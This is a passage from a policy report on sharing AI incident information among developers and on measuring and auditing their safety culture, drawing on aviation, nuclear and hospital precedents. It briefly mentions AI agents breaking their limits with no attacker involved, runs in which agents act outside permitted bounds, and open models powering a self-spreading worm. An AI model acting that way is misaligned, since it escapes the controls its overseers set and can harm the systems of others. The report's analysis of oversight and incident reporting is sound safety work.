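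MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, is more likely to receive such details because it shares them with a limited group. Its scheme started in 2024 and mainly covers attacks on systems that use AI. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on what companies should send when someone attacks an AI system and how to mark who else may see the information. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed a dedicated AI information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and power companies already have centres of this kind for cyber threats. All three schemes come from cybersecurity, so they have the same difficulty as the forum in handling an agent that breaks its limits with no attacker involved.

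Chris Meserole, who directs FMF, would rather strengthen existing channels than create new ones. He told Congress that building on trusted relationships is faster (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He has an interest in the answer, because his organisation runs one of those channels. But he is probably right about speed, since six companies that have already signed an agreement can exchange a warning today.

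A newer proposal comes closer to what the 2026 incidents required. On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia started after the Hugging Face breach, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Becomes The Newest Member Of Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI*, companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI agents, and the organisers would analyse them, tell the affected organisations, look for controls that fail repeatedly, and publish recommendations. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on its list in October. The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic matters most, since each disclosed several such incidents in 2026. When a questioner in Prague suggested that members would not really share with rivals, Nvidia's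 head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, conceded that some would ask whether sharing was good for their company, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). He also said that hundreds of applicants were waiting for approval, which shows interest in joining but is weak evidence that they would share information.

### Aviation's confidential reports

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited airlines as a precedent when he defended the talks with Anthropic and Google. The airlines' experience supports him, although it began with a failure to share information. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system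 for warning TWA's.

The FAA, which regulates US aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA cannot punish pilots, and the FAA pays for the system because it wants the information.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake can send NASA a description. Analysts read it and may call the sender for details. They then return the identifying part of the form to the sender, delete names and other identifying details from the rest, and add it to a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it. Because reporting is voluntary and NASA does not investigate most reports, the number of reports on a problem is a poor guide to how common it is.

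The sender also gets something in return. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the mistake was accidental,
- no crime or accident was involved,
- the pilot sent the report within ten days,
- the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the past five years.

Several of these features would work for AI, including a recipient that can't punish the sender. The promise of immunity should exclude deliberate conduct and serious harm, and it should cover only reports sent soon after the incident, so that a company can't wait to see whether anyone notices. Analysts who can phone the sender would learn much more than an agency that receives only four sentences on a form.

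Unlike a pilot, an AI engineer does not hold a licence, and her main fear is dismissal. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but no regulator can promise on an employer's behalf that she will keep her job. Her company has to make that promise, or the law has to protect her from dismissal.

Removing names is the feature of NASA's aviation reporting system that transfers worst to AI companies. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and a report of an early descent could have come from thousands of crews. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has six members, so a reader who knows that a report did not come from her own company has only five other companies to consider. The name of the test, the number of agents or the type of software will usually be enough to identify which one it was.

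A recipient could hide the source by collecting reports for six months and publishing only the lessons. But in the worked example, the other four developers would have had 3.8 incidents between them by then, so the delay would have removed almost all the benefit. A prompt warning between a few companies will nearly always reveal who sent it, so the sender's protection has to come from rules on what recipients may do with the warning, such as FMF's list of permitted uses, and from the kind of legal safe harbour that lawmakers could attach to official reports.

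Companies in a small industry can share safety information without anonymity, as US nuclear operators do. In 1977, a valve stuck open at an Ohio reactor and the operators misread what was happening. The operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island never received a proper warning, and in 1979 the same sequence led to a partial meltdown. US nuclear companies then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates accounts of what went wrong. Members can know which plant had the problem, but they keep the details within the industry. They accept this because an accident at one plant threatens public support for all of them. AI developers may now be in a similar position, since the Hugging Face breach led to demands to regulate companies that had nothing to do with it. The public sees very little of what members share, so an arrangement like this cannot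 replace reporting to governments.

### What competition law allows

US competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, but it doesn't forbid them from telling one another about a security flaw. Competition law is therefore a weaker objection to sharing safety information than it sounds, though it is the one companies raise most often. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covered technical signs of an attack and defences against it, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans.

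The same distinction could apply to a warning about the flaw in the worked example. "This version of the test software leaves a connection open, and here is the fix" is technical information, but "We will delay our next model until March if you delay yours" is an agreement to restrict output, even if both companies sincerely want time to fix the flaw. Other messages are harder to classify. For example, a developer that explains why a flaw is serious may reveal that it has stopped a training run, which can let rivals guess at a delay to its next model. The developer should describe the flaw and leave out the schedule, and a lawyer can check the message in less than a week.

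Officials from both parties doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption to share safety information. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory that has a concern. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was harsher, saying regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning keeping new competitors out. OpenAI says it needs no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

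Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. That request goes well beyond sharing safety information, and confusing the two makes sharing look more doubtful than it is. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower exemption for exchanging information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract information from AI systems. Their proposal would remove an excuse for not sharing this information, but would not let companies agree to slow development.

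A statement from the agencies would be quicker than a new law. The Justice Department was reportedly considering one in September, and companies can already ask it to review a planned arrangement in advance. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still inviting contributors to debate whether existing law was enough. Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, who can sue even when the government sees no problem. Existing statutes give limited help against such suits, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the protection in the main law on joint research as partial. A company that records what it shared and why will be in a better position if it is sued.

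### Secrets, leaks and the companies left out

A useful warning may contain a trade secret. If a developer explains that a flaw appears only with a certain training method, its rivals learn about the method. Contracts can restrict how recipients use the information, as FMF's agreement does, but an engineer can't forget a good idea when she returns to her own work. A developer can often describe the symptom, a test for it and the fix without revealing the method. It could share the remaining details with a neutral body such as MITRE, which does not build competing models.

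Export controls also complicate the sharing of safety information, because giving certain technical details to a foreign company, or to a foreign employee in the United States, can count as an export. Meserole has asked the government to clarify how these rules apply to such sharing, and whether the public could obtain information that a company voluntarily gives an agency. Both requests seem reasonable, and officials could answer them without a new law.

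Security limits how widely anyone should share safety information. Suppose each recipient has a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of leaking a warning before everyone has fixed the flaw. The chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five recipients, and about 91 per cent with 120, the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance. A warning that includes a working attack should therefore start in a small group.

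Small groups leave some companies out, however. Moonshot AI, which had its own incident, does not belong to FMF, and neither do Mistral and xAI. Matias and Zhang think the greater danger may lie outside the frontier developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and let it change its strategy as it spread. A company that adapts a free model for its customers may have no safety team and no contact at any of the six members. Leaving such companies out is also a competition problem, because members would fix flaws that their smaller rivals still had.

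Software companies already have a partial answer, which is to share information in stages. Whoever finds a flaw first gives the full details to the few organisations that can fix it. Once they have done so, or after a set period, the finder publishes a description that everyone else can use. For AI, the first group should include any developer whose systems have the flaw, whether or not it belongs to the forum. The period should be short, because smaller companies remain exposed until it ends. Developers of open models can publish a corrected version but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the public description has to include steps that users can take themselves.

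On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, so that lessons from serious cases would not stay within one country or company (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Governments will probably find it easiest to start with failures of test environments. A warning that a contractor's machines are online contains few trade secrets and gives an attacker little help once someone has disconnected them. Almost any developer could also check for the same mistake in an afternoon.

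## How safety culture is measured

Sharing warnings works only if employees notice faults and feel able to admit to them. Regulators, customers and rival developers would like to know which companies have such employees, but nobody can measure safety culture directly. They have to infer it from other evidence, and a company can make each kind of evidence look better than it should.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a company can game it |
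|---|---|---|
| Written commitments | What the company has promised | Copy a rival's wording and change nothing |
| Staff surveys | Whether people say they would raise a concern | Tie managers' bonuses to the score, so that they coach their teams |
| Interviews | What happened to a particular concern | Choose the interviewees, or have a lawyer sit in |
| Decisions under pressure | What the company gives up when safety costs time or money | Publicise the launches it delayed and keep quiet about the rest |
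| Speed of correction | Whether reports lead to changes | Mark a correction as finished before anyone tests it |
| Outcomes | Whether anyone came to harm | Define incidents narrowly, or look for fewer of them |

Hospitals and nuclear plants rely heavily on surveys to measure safety culture. Suppose 240 of a developer's 400 employees answer one, and 192 of them (80 per cent) say they could safely challenge a launch. The true share across the company could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of the other 160 employees feel they could, to 88 per cent, if all of them do. A company-wide average can also hide one team that is afraid to speak up, which matters a great deal if that team runs the most dangerous tests. Publishing results for each team would reveal the problem, but answers from a team of five aren't really anonymous.

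Decisions under pressure are harder to fake because they require giving something up. OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. In June its on-call staff advised that a suspicious test did not need to stop, and in August the company was holding back its largest planned training run. Citing only one of these decisions could make the company look better or worse, so an assessor should examine a random sample of comparable decisions, including ones that never became public.

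The median time to complete a correction can overstate how quickly a developer fixes problems, because it leaves out unfinished corrections. Suppose a developer owes 20 corrections after an incident, finishes the 12 easiest within a week and leaves the other eight open for a year. Its median is still less than a week. The developer should also publish how long the unfinished corrections have been open.

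Even an honest company can misjudge its safety by looking at outcomes. BP's refinery in Texas City recorded an unusually low injury rate in 2004, and in March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 workers. The injury rate mostly reflected slips and falls and had little to do with the condition of the equipment, but managers had treated it as a sign of safety. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it judged its safety by how often it gave customers wrong answers while its test environments became less secure.

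### The assessment of twelve developers

Most comparisons of AI companies use written commitments, because those are public. In the December 2025 assessment of twelve developers' safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored each company at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on every criterion. A company that barely mentions a subject gets 10 per cent, and one that describes a structured approach with important gaps gets 50. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each score.

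Three of the criteria concern culture, and the results differ too much for an average to be useful.

| Criterion | Highest scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top: leaders commit themselves to managing risk | Amazon, Anthropic, G42 and xAI, 50% each | Google DeepMind and Meta, 10% each |
| Risk culture: attention to risk is part of daily work | NVIDIA, 75%; Anthropic and xAI, 50% each | 8 of 12 companies at 10% or lower |
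| Speak-up culture: staff can raise concerns safely | Anthropic and G42, 90% each; Microsoft and xAI, 75% each | OpenAI, 25%; most others at 10% or lower |

Stelling and colleagues report that eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on speaking up, but they list higher scores for five, which leaves only seven.

NVIDIA earned its 75 per cent by promising to build attention to risk into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs, and hold regular safety drills. xAI received 50 per cent on the same criterion for saying only that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. OpenAI scored 25 per cent on speaking up, although it had published a full whistleblowing policy elsewhere. The researchers read only the frameworks, and OpenAI's contained no promise to protect people from retaliation.

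All these scores assess what companies publish, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI, the non-profit that carried out the assessment, helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with its framework. SaferAI discloses this, but G42's score of 90 per cent still deserves some caution.

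### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what developers do as well as what they promise. The institute's staff collected company documents, press reports and test results on nine developers up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each developer a 35-question survey, and five replied. The institute organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts then read it. Each expert graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

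| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The governance grade comes closest to measuring culture. One of its four indicators is whether employees seem able to report safety concerns, which the experts judged from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence. They found that conduct did not match policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Alibaba Cloud. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. By then, Anthropic had joined OpenAI in publishing a whistleblowing policy. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on how they would investigate reports and check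 that the reporting system worked.

xAI shows how far the two ratings can diverge. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 per cent for its promises to people who speak up, while the index gives it an F for governance as a whole. Both can be right, because a company can write a good promise and have little behind it. The ratings are not independent, though. SaferAI supplied the indicators and underlying evidence for the part of the index on safety frameworks, so an error there could affect both.

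The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies report and that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture. Missing evidence is a particular problem. The experts disagreed about whether having no reported cases of retaliation counted in favour of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Companies also gain marks in the index for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, said that the framework did not suit its way of developing them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection may be fair for some of the technical indicators, but releasing models in this way does not prevent a company from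 telling staff how to report dangers.

Both ratings quickly became outdated. Stelling and colleagues assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings that July. In early December, the Future of Life Institute website still listed the summer edition of the index, so the grades are based on evidence from before the Hugging Face breach and the disclosures that followed.

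### Why a count of reports misleads

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many events happen, what share of them people detect, and what share of the detected events they report. Counting reports would therefore be a simpler way to measure safety culture, but the result would be hard to interpret. The table shows two possible changes at a hypothetical company.

| | Events | Detected | Reported, of those detected | Reports |
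|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| After better monitoring and fairer treatment of staff | 80 | 70% | 80% | 45 |
| After managers punish people for mistakes | 120 | 30% | 30% | 11 |

In the second row, the company has become safer, but its reports have more than doubled. In the third row, it has become more dangerous, and its reports have fallen by almost half. A regulator that ranked companies higher for having fewer reports would reward the managers who punished people.

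For a study of drug errors published in 1996, Amy Edmondson surveyed staff in eight units of two hospitals while medical investigators recorded errors over six months. Well-led units had more recorded errors, though she had expected fewer. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units, and the ones he found most open were generally those with the most recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to discuss their mistakes, which let other people find them.

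Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors. The well-led units may actually have made more errors, perhaps because their patients needed more drugs. The study is good evidence that a high count can accompany good leadership, but it doesn't prove that a high count is a good sign. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) found a similar pattern among US airlines in the 1990s. Carriers with more recorded minor incidents tended to have slightly lower passenger death rates, though the relationship was weak.

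Tallies of AI incidents in 2026, such as the OECD's count of news reports and the Mitiga executive's list of company disclosures, differ, but they share the weakness of rising when journalists or developers search harder. OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. The same is true of other developers' reports, so a company with no published cases isn't necessarily the safest.

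Dividing the number of problems by the number of tests makes reviews comparable only if they count the same kind of problem. The UK AI Security Institute's review found a problem in about 1 in 12 runs, and Anthropic's first review found one in about 1 in 47,000. The institute counted any action outside the permitted bounds, whereas Anthropic looked for cases of access to another organisation's systems.

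A company can estimate some of what its count leaves out. The invented company could secretly stage 50 harmless boundary crossings and see how many its monitors catch. If they catch 35, its detection rate is about 70 per cent, though with so few trials the true rate could be from 56 to 81 per cent. Staff report 80 per cent of detected events, so dividing the 45 reports by 0.7 and then by 0.8 gives about 80 events, the original number. Real events may be harder to detect than staged ones, because staff can stage only what they have thought of.

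### Whether a better culture means fewer accidents

Measuring safety culture is worthwhile only if the scores are related to harm. Sara Singer and colleagues (2009) compared staff surveys with patient records at 91 US hospitals. Hospitals with better scores had fewer of the complications that good care should prevent. This relationship appeared in the answers of front-line staff but not in those of senior managers, so a developer that asks only its executives about safety will probably learn very little.

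Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) analysed safety culture surveys from almost every US nuclear plant. Plants with better scores tended to perform better at the time of the survey on measures such as unplanned shutdowns. The link with later performance was less consistent. The researchers could not test for an effect on serious accidents because there were none to study.

These correlations may arise partly because people rate safety lower after seeing a colleague get hurt. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) pooled earlier studies of workplace injuries and found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries.

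Studies of improvement programmes get closer to cause and effect, and their results are mixed:

- Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a programme that trained surgical teams at US veterans' hospitals to hold briefings and challenge one another. Surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent in a year at the 74 hospitals that had taken part, and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet done so. Nobody chose the hospitals at random, so the first group may have been keener to improve anyway.
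- Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) combined a short list of hygiene steps with work on safety culture in Michigan's intensive care units. The average rate of bloodstream infections from catheters fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of use within 18 months. There was no comparison group.
- An English programme copied the Michigan one. Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) found that infections fell there too, but that the decline did not speed up after staff received the training. It was probably part of a wider improvement.
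- The Safer Patients Initiative tried to change how whole British hospitals worked, starting with their leaders. Amirta Benning and colleagues (2011) compared nine participating hospitals with nine others, and found that care had improved in both groups with no additional effect from the programme.

Since around 1980, airlines have trained crews to question their captains. Salas and colleagues (2006) reviewed 28 evaluations of this training in aviation and other industries. Trainees liked it, but the effects on their learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not establish whether it made anyone safer. Crashes are so rare that even a large effect would be hard to detect.

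A good safety culture probably prevents some accidents. The evidence is better for teaching a team specific practices, such as holding a briefing before an operation, than for trying to transform an organisation all at once.

AI developers will find it even harder to test the link, because there are so few of them. With twelve companies, the correlation between culture scores and incident rates would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and most real correlations of this kind are weaker. It would be more practical to compare teams within a company, as Edmondson did with hospital units. A large developer may have dozens of teams running agents under the same rules and with the same monitors, which removes some of the differences that distort comparisons between companies.

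### What an auditor could examine

Outsiders cannot compare a developer's teams without access to its staff and records. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of frontier AI auditing that would provide some of this access. They argue that testing models in isolation misses risks that come from how a company makes decisions, so auditors should assess the whole organisation. They consider safety culture slow to change, so auditors would examine it in depth at intervals, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases. Automated monitoring would cover the fast-changing software.

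Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Culture would be hard to assess at the lowest level, where auditors can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second level, auditors would see more private information and take a broader view of the company's risks. They would have governance records, staff interviews and information on how the company divides its computing power.

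The amount of computing power a company allocates to safety work shows how much it gives up for safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. *Fortune* reported the next year, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. An auditor with access to the allocation records could have quickly checked whether that was true.

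Governance records and interviews are most useful together. An auditor could pick several launches at random, read what people wrote before each decision, and then interview the person who objected, the product lead and the executive separately about what happened. If the executive remembers a thorough debate and the person who objected remembers a five-minute call, the auditor has found a disagreement that policy documents would not show.

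Interviews can also help estimate how many concerns never reach the official log. Suppose the log contains 30 concerns from the past year. Auditors privately interview a random sample of staff and hear about 20 concerns, of which eight, or 40 per cent, are in the log. If the log contains about the same share of all concerns, the total is roughly 75 (30 divided by 0.4), and about 45 were never logged. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The true total is probably higher, because people who are afraid to use the log may not trust an auditor either.

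The method works only if staff can speak freely. The auditors, not the company, should choose whom to interview, and managers should never see the notes. Former employees should be able to take part without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria, and would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Boards and executives would receive the full report, but outsiders might get only a summary or a redacted version. The auditors should write that version, because a company with a say in it will probably want to remove criticism of its managers.

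*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The access those auditors get will matter more than the deadline. An auditor who is allowed to read only written policies, or to interview only people the company has picked, could add very little to the existing ratings.
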